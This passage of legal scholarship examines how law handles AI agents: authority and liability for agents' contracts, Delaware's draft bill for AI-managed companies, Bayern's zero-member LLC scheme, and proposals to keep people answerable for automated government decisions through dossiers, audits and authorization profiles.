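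Kolt proposes three principles for new technical and legal infrastructure. *Inclusivity* means that AI agents should serve wider social interests as well as their users. *Visibility* means that outsiders should be able to learn more about how agents are developed and used. *Liability* means dividing responsibility among the people who design, operate and use agents.

Kolt's concerns are most convincing for agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible online. Purchasing agents are easier to control, because spending limits built into the payment and signing systems work regardless of the agent's goals. But a $40,000 order can be within those limits and still be unwise, so the board still has a duty to supervise.

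Dividing liability among several companies is also difficult. Ashfords suggests that responsibility should depend on who controlled the agent, including who configured it and who could have suspended it. A vendor may accept this in principle and still cap its liability at a year's fees. The manufacturer could then owe the steel supplier far more than it could recover from the vendor.

### Exceeding authority in a company and in government

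When a company's agent exceeds its authority, the usual consequence is financial. The company may have to honour the contract or pay damages, and can then try to recover the loss from a vendor. When an official exceeds a legal power, the act may be void, as the dockers' suspensions were in *Barnard*. An outsider's reasonable belief that the official had the power usually can't make the act valid.

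Company law was once closer to public law. Courts treated contracts outside a company's stated purposes as void, which hurt outsiders who had dealt with the company in good faith. Legislatures in Britain and the United States have largely abolished that rule. They have been less willing to let officials gain powers by appearing to have them, because limits on those powers protect the legislature's choices and public money. A supplier therefore takes a greater risk selling to the US government than to a company, since the government normally honours a contract only if its agent had actual authority.

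The stricter rule helps the warehouse worker, who wants to show that the letter ending the payments had no legal effect. But it can hurt people who rely on official advice. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder with a disability pension asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an outdated rule, so he worked extra hours and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that the wrong advice could not entitle him to money the statute denied him. If the benefits agency's AI agent wrongly told the warehouse worker that a part-time job would not affect the payments, an American court would probably reach the same result, even though an airline passenger misled by a chatbot received compensation.

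## Companies with an AI agent as manager

People run the company in the hypothetical purchasing agent example, but Delaware is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage, with no person required to take part in daily decisions. An AI agent can't fill this role as a director of a Delaware corporation, because directors must be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. It protects its owners, called members, from its debts but needs no board, and its members can arrange its management almost as they like in an operating agreement.

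### Bayern's company without members

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility already lets software run a company with no human members. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* relies on a model LLC statute that a number of states have adopted, and the scheme has three steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
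2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person puts money into the company and resigns.

The program, which is not a legal person and owns nothing, now controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue. The third step is difficult because under the model statute an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, since the statute doesn't list it among the rules that agreements cannot change. If that reading is wrong, two LLCs could each become the other's only member.

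Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer reject this reading. The 90 days give a company time to find a new member if, for example, its only one dies. A court could doubt that legislators who let members adjust that period meant to let a company go without members forever. It is also odd for an operating agreement to keep binding a company when no one who could agree to it remains.

State laws differ too. Delaware's LLC statute dissolves a company without members unless someone joins within a set period, and it defines a manager as a "person", which excludes software. According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State thought AI probably could not start an LLC because of "human touches" in the state's rules. This is less of an obstacle to Bayern's scheme, in which a person starts the company.

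No court appears to have ruled on the question. The critics have the better argument about companies with no members, but anyone who wants software to run a company can largely do so by keeping one human member who lets the program decide everything.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reading but thought it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest would help them most. A company would also give a program a name to trade under and hide that no person controlled it.

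LoPucki doubted that states could prevent AI agents from managing companies. States often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another. States also compete for registration fees, so each has a reason to be lenient.

The prediction about crime is speculative, and criminals can already hide behind a shell company with a paid human nominee. The point about fees is better supported, because Delaware officials have openly mentioned revenue as a benefit of their plan.

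### State laws against AI personhood

Several states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also covers animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI in 2024.

These laws would block the approach described in Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2024), in which the law makes AI itself a legal person that can serve as a director, officer or manager. They have much less effect on Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person. A Utah court could recognise such an LLC without recognising the software that runs it as a legal person.

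Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would bar AI systems from being legal persons and from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the legislative session ends on 31 December 2026.

Even a ban like Ohio's might not keep out an AI-managed company formed elsewhere. American courts usually decide questions about a company's management and its owners' liability under the law of the state where the company was formed. If Delaware allowed AI managers, an Ohio court would have to decide whether Ohio's policy against them was strong enough to justify an exception.

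### The Delaware draft

In 2025 the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents, a supervised trial in which some ordinary rules don't apply. This led to a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

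An AIC has exactly one member, which puts in the money and chooses an AI agent as manager. The company can sue, be sued and pursue any lawful business except banking. It dissolves if it has no member, and one AIC can't be the member of another. The draft therefore rules out both versions of Bayern's scheme.

The draft calls the manager "an agent of the AIC". This departs from the usual American view of software as a tool and would let courts apply the ordinary rules on an agent's authority to the manager's contracts. If the company loses its AI agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint another AI agent within 30 days.

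The founding document must describe the nature, purpose and scope of the business in reasonable detail. The company has power to act only within that description, and the draft treats outsiders as knowing what the company's public filings contain. If an AIC formed to buy packaging orders steel, the draft doesn't declare the contract void, but the supplier would have trouble claiming that it reasonably believed the AI agent had authority to make the purchase. This would partly revive the rule confining companies to their stated purposes, which American legislatures have largely abolished.

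The AI agent must document every action in a signed record, and the signature can be electronic. The member can inspect these records, and the state can demand them during the trial. They would help a court reconstruct what happened, but the software whose conduct is in dispute would have written them.

The law firm Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026) describes limits that companies must encode in the AI agent, which then checks each action against them. The June draft does not require this. The applicant only has to explain its emergency measures and swear that it can terminate the agent.

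### What the company knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish when software made the decision. Under the draft, a court would presume that the AI agent and its company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

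These presumptions would have simplified the question in *Quoine*, the Singapore case about trading programs, where judges had to examine a programmer's state of mind. If the steel supplier were an AIC whose AI agent had noted the buyer's mistake, the court would start by presuming that the supplier knew about it.

However, the presumption about knowledge may be too broad. A language model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training, many with no apparent connection to the transaction. The draft doesn't explain what a company must prove to rebut the presumption.

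Neither presumption covers the member. A creditor who accuses the member of misconduct, such as letting the company act outside its stated purpose, has to show what the people there knew or should have known.

### Admission and the trial

Every AIC would have to go through the trial. A committee would decide which applicants to admit. Its ten voting members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, the chair of the AI Commission, four people chosen by the governor and two chosen by the Secretary of State. The first four could each send someone in their place. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application.

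Applicants can ask for exemptions from particular Delaware laws, regulations and licensing requirements. The agency that administers a rule can refuse an exemption, and the committee can't overrule it. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Delaware's 2026 ban on medical licences for AI agents, which Morrison Foerster lists among the state's AI laws, might be open to exemption, although the licensing authorities would probably refuse.

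Two definitions make the trial narrower than public descriptions suggest. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that the member may be a person or an entity. The chapter on AICs allows both, but the chapter on the trial admits only entities organised in Delaware and defines "entity" to exclude individuals. The same definition limits whom an AIC may deal with in a test, so a company could buy steel from a supplier but apparently couldn't sell shoes to an individual shopper.

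Before dealing with a business, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that Delaware doesn't endorse the test, and when the test will end. A person the company injures by accident doesn't receive these disclosures beforehand.

Nobody could challenge the committee's decisions under Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, the statute that normally lets courts review agencies. Under the draft, admissions, refusals and the committee's suspensions are also not "otherwise appealable". A state can't block federal constitutional claims this way, but a competitor who thought the committee had admitted a dangerous business would have little else to rely on. Applicants' records would also be exempt from public disclosure, a concern raised in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). It would be hard to criticise a decision without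 seeing the application.

The Court of Chancery would hear all disputes over an AIC's test transactions, and appeals from it go to the Supreme Court. The Chief Justice, who would have a seat on the committee, might therefore have to step aside in a case about a company that the committee had admitted.

The trial would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it, but the committee's final report is not due until six months after the last test. If the programme took the full six months allowed to start, legislators might have to decide on an extension before seeing the report.

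### The capital rule

An ordinary Delaware LLC needs no minimum capital. An AIC must stay "adequately capitalized", which means that it must:

- be able to continue as a going concern;
- have enough capital for its business;
- pay its debts as they fall due;
- have total assets greater than its liabilities plus a minimum amount; and
- hold cash, or investments nearly as safe as cash, at least equal to that minimum.

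The Secretary of State sets the minimum. If it is $250,000, an AIC with $400,000 in liabilities must have more than $650,000 in assets, including at least $250,000 in cash. The company would pass with $700,000 in assets, $300,000 of it in cash.

For example, a company's AI agent might have chemicals delivered to the wrong address, where they ruin $2 million of goods belonging to a neighbouring business. The company would owe the neighbour for the full loss.

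| Invented figures | Before the accident | After the accident | After the member adds capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities | $400,000 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Assets must exceed | $650,000 | $2.65 million | $2.65 million |
| Actual assets | $700,000 | $700,000 | Just over $2.65 million |
| Adequately capitalised? | Yes | No, short by just over $1.95 million | Yes |

If the member adds nothing, the creditors share $700,000, or about 29 cents for each dollar they are owed. If the member covers the whole shortfall, the creditors can be paid in full.

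The amount is less certain while the company disputes the claim. The draft counts "contingent" liabilities, which may or may not become due, but doesn't explain how to value them. If accountants gave the neighbour a 25 percent chance of winning and counted the claim as $500,000, the shortfall would be just over $450,000. If they counted every claim in full, even a weak lawsuit for a large sum could leave the company undercapitalised.

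### Whether the member must cover the loss

Under section 81-303, the company's debts are the company's alone, and the member isn't liable for them "by way of contribution or otherwise" just for being the member. A creditor also can't hold the member liable merely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, provided that the company was adequately capitalised when it acted, as it was in the example.

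Sections 81-402 and 81-403 appear to remove much of this protection. The member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", with no upper limit. The member owes these contributions to the company, whose creditors may enforce the duty. Under a literal reading, the neighbour could make the member pay the missing $1.95 million into the company and then collect the damages from the company.

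A court could reconcile the sections by treating the contribution as the member's own debt to the company, separate from the company's debt to the neighbour. This reading fits the draft's wording, but it leaves very little of the limited liability the draft is supposed to offer. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that limited liability was the incentive to join the trial, and compared it to the protection any LLC provides.

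The member would argue that the duty covers only ordinary shortfalls, such as cash that runs low between sales. It could also cite section 81-604, which applies to dissolved companies and limits a member's total liability for certain remaining claims to what the member received from the company after dissolution. A member who dissolved the company the day after the accident and took nothing out might claim to owe nothing. The neighbour would reply that the duty to add capital had already arisen, and that nothing in section 81-403 cancels it.

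The literal reading is slightly stronger, because section 81-403 expressly lets creditors enforce the duty and has no exception for large losses. But a legislature that wanted unlimited liability is unlikely to have written section 81-303. The legislature could remove the conflict by adding a sentence that caps the amount a member must contribute.

The shield has other gaps:

- **Sufficient capital.** The neighbour could argue that a business able to cause a $2 million loss in one delivery never had enough capital with $700,000. If the court agreed, the company was not adequately capitalised when it acted, even though it passed the numerical test.
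- **Later acts.** If the AI agent keeps trading after the accident while the company is short of capital, creditors can use the instrument and agency arguments for whatever it does next. They would still have to prove them. The summary in PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, that limited liability would not apply to an undercapitalised company, is therefore too simple.
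- **Misconduct.** The member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, or let it do business that the member should have known was outside the stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include cases where the violator only should have known that the law prohibited such conduct, which is broader than the usual meaning.
- **Long contracts.** When a test ends, the member must carry on any continuing duties or find someone else to do so. For a three-year steel contract, this could make the member responsible for deliveries and payments after the company has closed.

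Even without the shield, creditors might not be paid. The member in the trial must itself be a company or similar entity, and its owners usually have limited liability too. A manufacturer could set up a small subsidiary to serve as the member. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft applies the continuing capital test only to the AIC. The committee could protect creditors by requiring more money or a guarantee from the parent company as a condition of admission.

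Under the draft, the member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member may sue in the AIC's name. While the AIC is in business, the member would therefore have to sue itself to enforce those duties. Creditors can enforce the duty to add capital, but the draft gives them no similar right to challenge careless supervision.

### The case for the new company

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, set out the sponsors' case. They cite a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They think a ban would fail and would push the activity offshore or onto anonymous networks. A registered company, they argue,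 would give injured people someone to sue, leave a record of what the AI agent did, and let officials shut it down.

AI agents already do business. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, orders stock and hires employees. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patrick Callahan, who chaired the subcommittee, pointed to Morgan Stanley's decision to give AI agents access to its trading platforms. He argued that it is unclear who is responsible when such transactions go wrong.

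That last claim is doubtful. When an identifiable company uses an AI agent, existing law generally treats the agent's contracts as the company's own. If a manufacturer moved its purchasing agent into an AIC, its steel supplier could no longer sue the manufacturer, which owns factories, and would have to sue a company with perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. An AIC would add a defendant only where nobody knows who runs an AI agent, and people who want to stay anonymous are unlikely to apply to a state committee.

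The sponsors' case is stronger when an AIC is compared with an ordinary LLC. A business can already put its AI agent in a subsidiary with almost no money and one passive human manager, without telling anyone that software makes the decisions. An AIC would have to hold capital, put "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, keep records and warn the businesses it deals with. A supplier that got the warning could ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the parent company.

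### The case against it

Jenkins (2026) asks in *Alternative Entities* why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. He also reports that law professor Ann Lipton doubts the liability shield would work. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped. According to Fasken, other critics call the new company a "solution in search of a problem".

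Baker's objection is most persuasive for accidents. Unlike the steel supplier, the neighbour with the ruined goods could not refuse to deal with the AIC or charge it more. Ordinary companies cause the same problem, and American law accepts it partly because limited liability encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run. But people run those businesses, and they can be sued or prosecuted for their own wrongdoing. Without them, accident victims depend more on the company's capital, so the minimum capital the Secretary sets may be the most important part of the draft.

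Directors' and officers' insurance normally covers managers' personal liability. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC a possible new challenge for those insurers. The draft lets a company buy cover against the member's liability but doesn't require any insurance.

It is also unclear which businesses could take part. Apart from banking, the draft itself excludes no type of lawful business, however dangerous. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but didn't think a company would do that in the real world. Federal nuclear law would still apply, and the committee could refuse to let the company take part.

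### Norm Ai's interest and the inquiry in Congress

Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal work, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies that want to use AICs. It could gain customers or influence if AICs became popular. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez invite businesses that build AI agents to help develop the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the article promoting the plan came from the official who would run it and the founder of the firm helping to build it.

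The draft gives Norm Ai no official role or exclusive rights, and companies often help states write business law. The closeness would matter less if outsiders could read the applications or ask a court to review the committee's decisions. Because they can't, the committee should at least require its members to disclose any dealings with Norm Ai and the applicants.

Delaware has a financial interest as well. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". The trial would raise little, since 1,000 AICs paying the draft's annual tax of $1,000 would bring in $1 million. The larger benefit would come later, if a permanent law attracted businesses that might otherwise register elsewhere.

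On 26 October 2026, Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer about the plan. According to TechSpot, Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

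As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the legislature, Quinn reported. Legislators return in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, Delaware's constitution requires three-fifths of the members of each house to approve it.

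## Proposals to keep people answerable for decisions

Delaware's draft and Li's plan for AI directors would each let AI agents make decisions in a new setting. Most other reformers worry instead that someone may lose a payment or a right and find that nobody is answerable for it. Some would reserve certain decisions for people. Others would let agencies automate decisions if they keep detailed records and submit to audits. Still others would make a named official responsible for each AI agent, or have developers build agents that refuse unlawful orders.

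### Reserving decisions for people

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments cannot legitimately leave some decisions to software, however well it performs. It calls these decisions the "non-delegable core". A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgment about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance. Under this proposal, a person must be present when the decision is made, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the results later is not enough.

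Engin and colleagues accept that software can be more consistent than an office full of officials. They also accept that it can be easier to inspect and challenge, which they call answerability. They distinguish this from accountability, which requires someone whom others can punish, remove or overrule. In their view, adding a second AI system to check the first doesn't help, because it lengthens the chain of responsibility without ending it in a person. Having people write the software's rules isn't enough either, because the core consists of decisions that rules written in advance can't settle. They also expect the problem to grow as systems improve, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right.

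Engin and colleagues give a single welfare determination as an example of a decision that can fall within the core. Ending the warehouse worker's payment probably qualifies, because whether someone with a back injury can work depends on circumstances that no rule fully anticipates, and a family that loses its home may never get it back. The AI agent could draft the letter, but a caseworker would have to make the decision. Continuing a payment is harder to fit under any of the four criteria, so the agency could probably automate that. This would resemble California's rule for health insurers, which reserves medical refusals for professionals.

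The proposal has two weaknesses. First, its boundaries are vague, and Engin and colleagues leave later work to define them for particular fields. Almost any decision about money can have irreversible consequences for someone poor enough. Second, they move quickly from claiming that a person must answer for each decision to claiming that a person must be present at each one. British ministers have long answered to Parliament for decisions they never saw, and Engin and colleagues themselves treat the minister as a model of clear accountability. If they replied that an official did consider each of those cases, then the official's judgment would be part of what matters, and their argument was supposed to leave that judgment aside.

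### The dispute over a right to a human decision

A right to a human decision would belong to the person affected, who could insist on it, whereas a rule reserving a decision for humans binds the agency even if no one complains. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, examines whether the reasons given for such a right resemble those that led international law to recognise other new human rights. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common opposing argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They think this argument ignores the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about human beings.

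In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considered four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide: overall accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and the wider effects on society. Huq found that none supports the right in general. Huq also points out that every machine decision involves people, because someone has to design and train the tool. The dispute is therefore mainly about when people are involved.

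Some object that machines judge people by statistics about others rather than as individuals. Huq doubts that machines use only such statistics or that officials always look at the individual. This reply is stronger for AI agents, since the benefits agency's software reads the worker's own medical file, while a hurried caseworker might rely on a rule of thumb about bad backs.

The wider effects of automation are more troubling. Automation makes it easier for a government to use its powers, so it may use them more often. Requiring a human decision-maker would slow the government down. Huq accepts that this could justify keeping people in charge of lethal drones, but thinks the argument depends on the power in question. In a benefits office, the same requirement would slow new awards as well as wrongful terminations. Huq sympathises with the concern that automation shifts power towards the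 state and large companies, but doubts that scattered individuals could use a personal right to shift it back. That doubt seems justified for disability benefits, because people who are ill, or who never open the agency's letter, are unlikely to invoke the right.

Huq would consider replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq says more work is needed on what this requires. *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese's review of Huq's article for The Regulatory Review, describes the aim as better decisions, whether people or machines make them. It also suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade over time.

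Huq includes welfare determinations among the decisions that machines could plausibly make, but it is hard to design a good test for the ability to work. Old files record officials' decisions, which may have been wrong. A welfare agency could check whether people found jobs after their payments ended, but some of them may have worked through serious pain because they had no other income. Before anyone could enforce the right Huq proposes, the agency would have to define what counts as a correct decision.

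Although their conclusions differ, Huq and Engin and colleagues would both leave moral judgments to people. Huq's reason is technical. Huq discusses tools that predict a defined quantity from past data, and sees no prospect of them making ethical decisions in the foreseeable future. Language models have made that limit less obvious because they can discuss a moral problem at length. If machines became good at moral judgment, Huq's reason for excluding them would no longer apply, but Engin and colleagues would still require a person who could be held to account.

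### Whether automation strengthens or weakens an agency

*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) makes a more positive case for automation. American administrative law tries to ensure that agencies decide expertly and stay under democratic control, and Coglianese argues that well-run automation could do both better than the present system. As an example of expertise, Coglianese cites an algorithm that predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide. The government's health service for veterans adopted it because it outperformed experienced psychiatrists, one of whom said that trained experts were "no good at it".

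On democratic control, Coglianese points out that a national programme normally depends on thousands of officials, who may stray from the legislature's instructions or neglect them. Software that people have designed and tested to follow the statute would apply it more uniformly. Coglianese also thinks an agency could meet its duty to give reasons by explaining in general terms how a system works and showing that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

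That kind of explanation would help a court decide whether to trust the system. Due process would still require reasons specific to the warehouse worker's case.

Coglianese himself has a reservation about empathy. Existing offices can be cold too, but an automated agency would have to make sure people could still speak to a human being who would acknowledge their situation. Huq suggests that some claimants might prefer a machine, because people who depend on welfare often face stigma. The benefits agency could offer both, with a phone line to caseworkers who can pause a termination, so that they can offer the worker more than sympathy.

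Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency that doesn't understand its own software has given up the expertise and flexibility that justified its power, even if it gives everyone proper notice and a hearing. Hiring human contractors does not cause the same problem, because contractors can know the subject, use discretion and explain themselves. If software makes the decisions and nobody at the agency understands it, Congress has no reason to delegate to the agency instead of hiring the vendor directly.

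Calo and Citron would still have agencies adopt new tools, but only those that strengthen the reasons for having an agency. One of their examples is a system that the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina used to identify officers at risk of misconduct. Predictions became more accurate, and misconduct fell. At the benefits agency, software that showed caseworkers where two medical reports conflicted would pass this test. An AI agent that replaced the caseworkers might fail it even if it made fewer mistakes, because after a few years nobody at the agency could tell when it was wrong.

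The disagreement is partly about whether an agency's expertise lies in the accuracy of its results, as Coglianese holds, or in its officials, as Calo and Citron hold. The two are connected, because an agency can't measure accuracy unless it employs people who can recognize a correct decision.

Calo and Citron's evidence comes mostly from systems that ended up in court. They acknowledge that these may be the worst cases, or only the ones that came to light. Their complaint that software is inflexible applies less to AI agents, but their concern about lost knowledge applies more, since a vendor builds and updates the agent. They blame much of the turn to automation on legislatures that underfund agencies. The invented director wants an AI agent because the underfunded agency has too few caseworkers. Rules about software can't fix that shortage, but money to hire more caseworkers would.

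### A dossier and an audit

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would let agencies automate if they made their systems easier to oversee. Each system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases would need a "Model and System Dossier", which would join the administrative record, the body of evidence and reasons that a court examines when it reviews a decision. The dossier would cover:

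- what the system does, whether it advises or decides, and whether human reviewers ever disagree with it in practice;
- where its data comes from and what is missing;
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people and types of case;
- how it failed when testers tried to break it, and what the agency did about that;
- how the agency will notice if performance declines;
- what anyone can reconstruct about a single decision;
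- every change to the system;
- who is responsible for it and who may authorise changes; and
- what the vendor's contract lets the agency inspect.

How detailed the dossier must be would depend on the stakes. Caputo says software that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, while software that sorts the post would need less. People challenging a decision could rely on gaps in the dossier, such as a known fault that the agency had not fixed.

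Caputo also proposes "deference to audit". Judges can't easily tell whether a complex model works, so they would instead ask whether the agency had tested it to a set standard and had someone independent verify the results. If it had, the court would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. The auditors would include units inside each agency, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A central office would review the systems with the greatest impact.

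This is a sensible way to use judges' skills, but the presumption must cover only technical questions. Whether someone who can do two hours of desk work a day is "able to work" depends on what the statute means, and courts no longer defer to agencies on that. An audit can easily hide a legal error. The AI agent might agree with experienced caseworkers in 96 percent of test files, but if the caseworkers had misread the statute, the score would show only that the agent had learned their mistake.

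A dossier also doesn't give the director any legal power. A court could find that the agency had documented its AI agent perfectly and still hold that the statute required a person to decide.

Remedies are also difficult. Setting aside every decision that a faulty system made could leave huge numbers of people without a settled decision, including many whom the fault never affected. Caputo would therefore sometimes let the decisions stand while the agency corrects the problem. For the warehouse worker, that could mean more months without income. Caputo accepts that a court may have to set the decisions aside if the system systematically refused eligible people. Caputo also suggests orders aimed at a particular fault, such as restoring payments only to recipients whose files contained the evidence that the system had misread. Vendors could show trade secrets to the court and the challenger's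 experts in confidence. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights.

### A vendor's model update

The rest of Caputo's proposal deals with software that changes after the agency has approved it. A "material" change would trigger new procedure. To decide whether a change is material, Caputo would look at whether it alters the results, the factors behind them, the effects on particular groups, or the basic design of the model.

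In this invented example, the vendor wants to replace the model in the benefits agency's AI agent. The agency runs both versions on the same 4,000 closed files, and experienced caseworkers have agreed on the right answer for each.

| Invented figures | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent would end | 200 | 204 |
| Payments it would end wrongly | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong terminations among 400 people with psychiatric conditions | 2 | 10 |
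| Wrong terminations among the other 3,600 people | 18 | 8 |
| Terminations that depend on an unanswered letter | 4 | 40 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise this update as an improvement, because the number of terminations hardly changes and total errors fall. If the test files are typical of all 200,000 recipients, wrong terminations would drop from 1,000 to 900 overall but rise from 100 to 500 among the 20,000 recipients with psychiatric conditions.

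The last row suggests why. The new model often treats silence as a sign of recovery, but someone with severe depression may not open their post. Ten errors is a small number, so the agency should test more files of this kind before relying on the comparison.

Under Caputo's approach, the change is material because it affects one group very differently and changes the reasons for decisions. An agency that looked only at the overall results would probably call it immaterial. Caputo's approach would require the agency to update the dossier, announce the change and explain what it expects to happen. Recipients' advisers could then warn their clients to answer every letter.

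This is a lighter duty than the usual American procedure for making a rule, in which the agency publishes a proposal and considers the public's comments. But Caputo also argues that a model change can amend a rule in substance, in which case the agency should follow the normal procedure for amending it. Caputo says only that the requirements should grow with the significance of the change, so it is unclear where the lighter duty ends. If officials had written a rule that counted silence as evidence of recovery, they would have needed to follow the full procedure, and it is hard to see why the agency should be exempt when the same instruction arrives in a software update. The agency should reject the update or stop the AI agent from treating a missing reply as medical evidence.

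The agency can do this only if its contract lets it keep the old model while it tests the new one. A vendor with many customers may prefer to retire old versions quickly, so the agency needs to secure that right before it signs.

A system's performance can also decline without any update. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims that then has to assess people with long COVID. Engin and colleagues add that some harms appear only as a pattern across many decisions, each of which looks acceptable by itself. They would extend the non-delegable core to such patterns by requiring continuous monitoring and an institution with the power to correct any problems found.

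### When AI may take part in governing AI

Checking thousands of files after every update takes a lot of work, so the agency may want a second AI system to do it. In the earlier paper on delegating AI governance to AIs, Caputo would subject such an arrangement to the same limits and requirement to give reasons that administrative law imposes on agencies. Caputo would also let people affected by the system's proposals comment on them, and would require the system to address those comments.

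Some subjects may be too important to delegate to AI. Caputo's examples are military use of autonomous AI and the thresholds at which an AI system's risks become critical. People would design the rules on these subjects, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI that helped. People could delegate less sensitive work more freely. For example, an AI system might decide how to divide a limited number of safety testers among possible dangers, with a person approving any large shift.

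At the benefits agency, the second system could run every test file and report that errors had risen among people with psychiatric conditions, and an official would then decide whether to accept the update. This would meet Engin and colleagues' objection to using one AI system to oversee another, because a person would hold final responsibility. The official would need a way to notice when the second system was wrong, so caseworkers should review a sample of its results by hand.

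### A named official and a written limit

All of this depends on knowing which official is responsible. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a World Economic Forum proposal for an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", a single record of what an AI agent may do, in what context and under what conditions, and who oversees it. Each profile applies to a particular use, so the same software could have wide powers in one office and narrow ones in another. When several agents work together, one profile covers them all.

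Duet argues that organisations need such records because AI agents lack the caution that employers take for granted in staff. In one experiment, an AI agent called Mona ran a café in Stockholm and ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. A human manager would probably have avoided this without a written rule.

A profile for the benefits agency might look like this.

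| Step | What the AI agent may do | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting records | Request medical and earnings records for recipients due for review | The head of the records office |
| Asking questions | Write to recipients, giving a caseworker's phone number | The head of reviews |
| Proposing a termination | Draft the letter and list the evidence for and against | The caseworker who reads the file and decides |
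| Ending a payment | Nothing, because the payment system rejects its attempts | The director, who set this limit |
| Changing the model | Nothing until the agency has tested the new version | The director, who approves each change |

A profile, like a dossier, can't expand anyone's legal powers. If the profile wrongly allowed the AI agent to end payments, it would at least show who made the mistake.

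The named person must also control what they answer for. Green criticised oversight policies for shifting blame onto front-line staff, and naming the caseworker as responsible for the whole system would do the same. In the table, the caseworker answers for reading the file and deciding, while the director answers for the AI agent's limits and model.

Choosing the right official is harder when several levels of government are involved. Engin and colleagues give the example of Scotland and Wales, which run their own health services, while the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices that use AI. They argue that authority should be traceable to the level of government that has the constitutional mandate for the service. By that reasoning, if a national ministry built an AI agent and a regional agency used it to end regional benefits, an official at the agency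 should answer for the decisions.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person without working out how the two will function together. The person might be there to correct errors, keep the service running when the software fails, give the decision legitimacy, treat people with dignity or take responsibility. They want lawmakers to choose the person's role deliberately and to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

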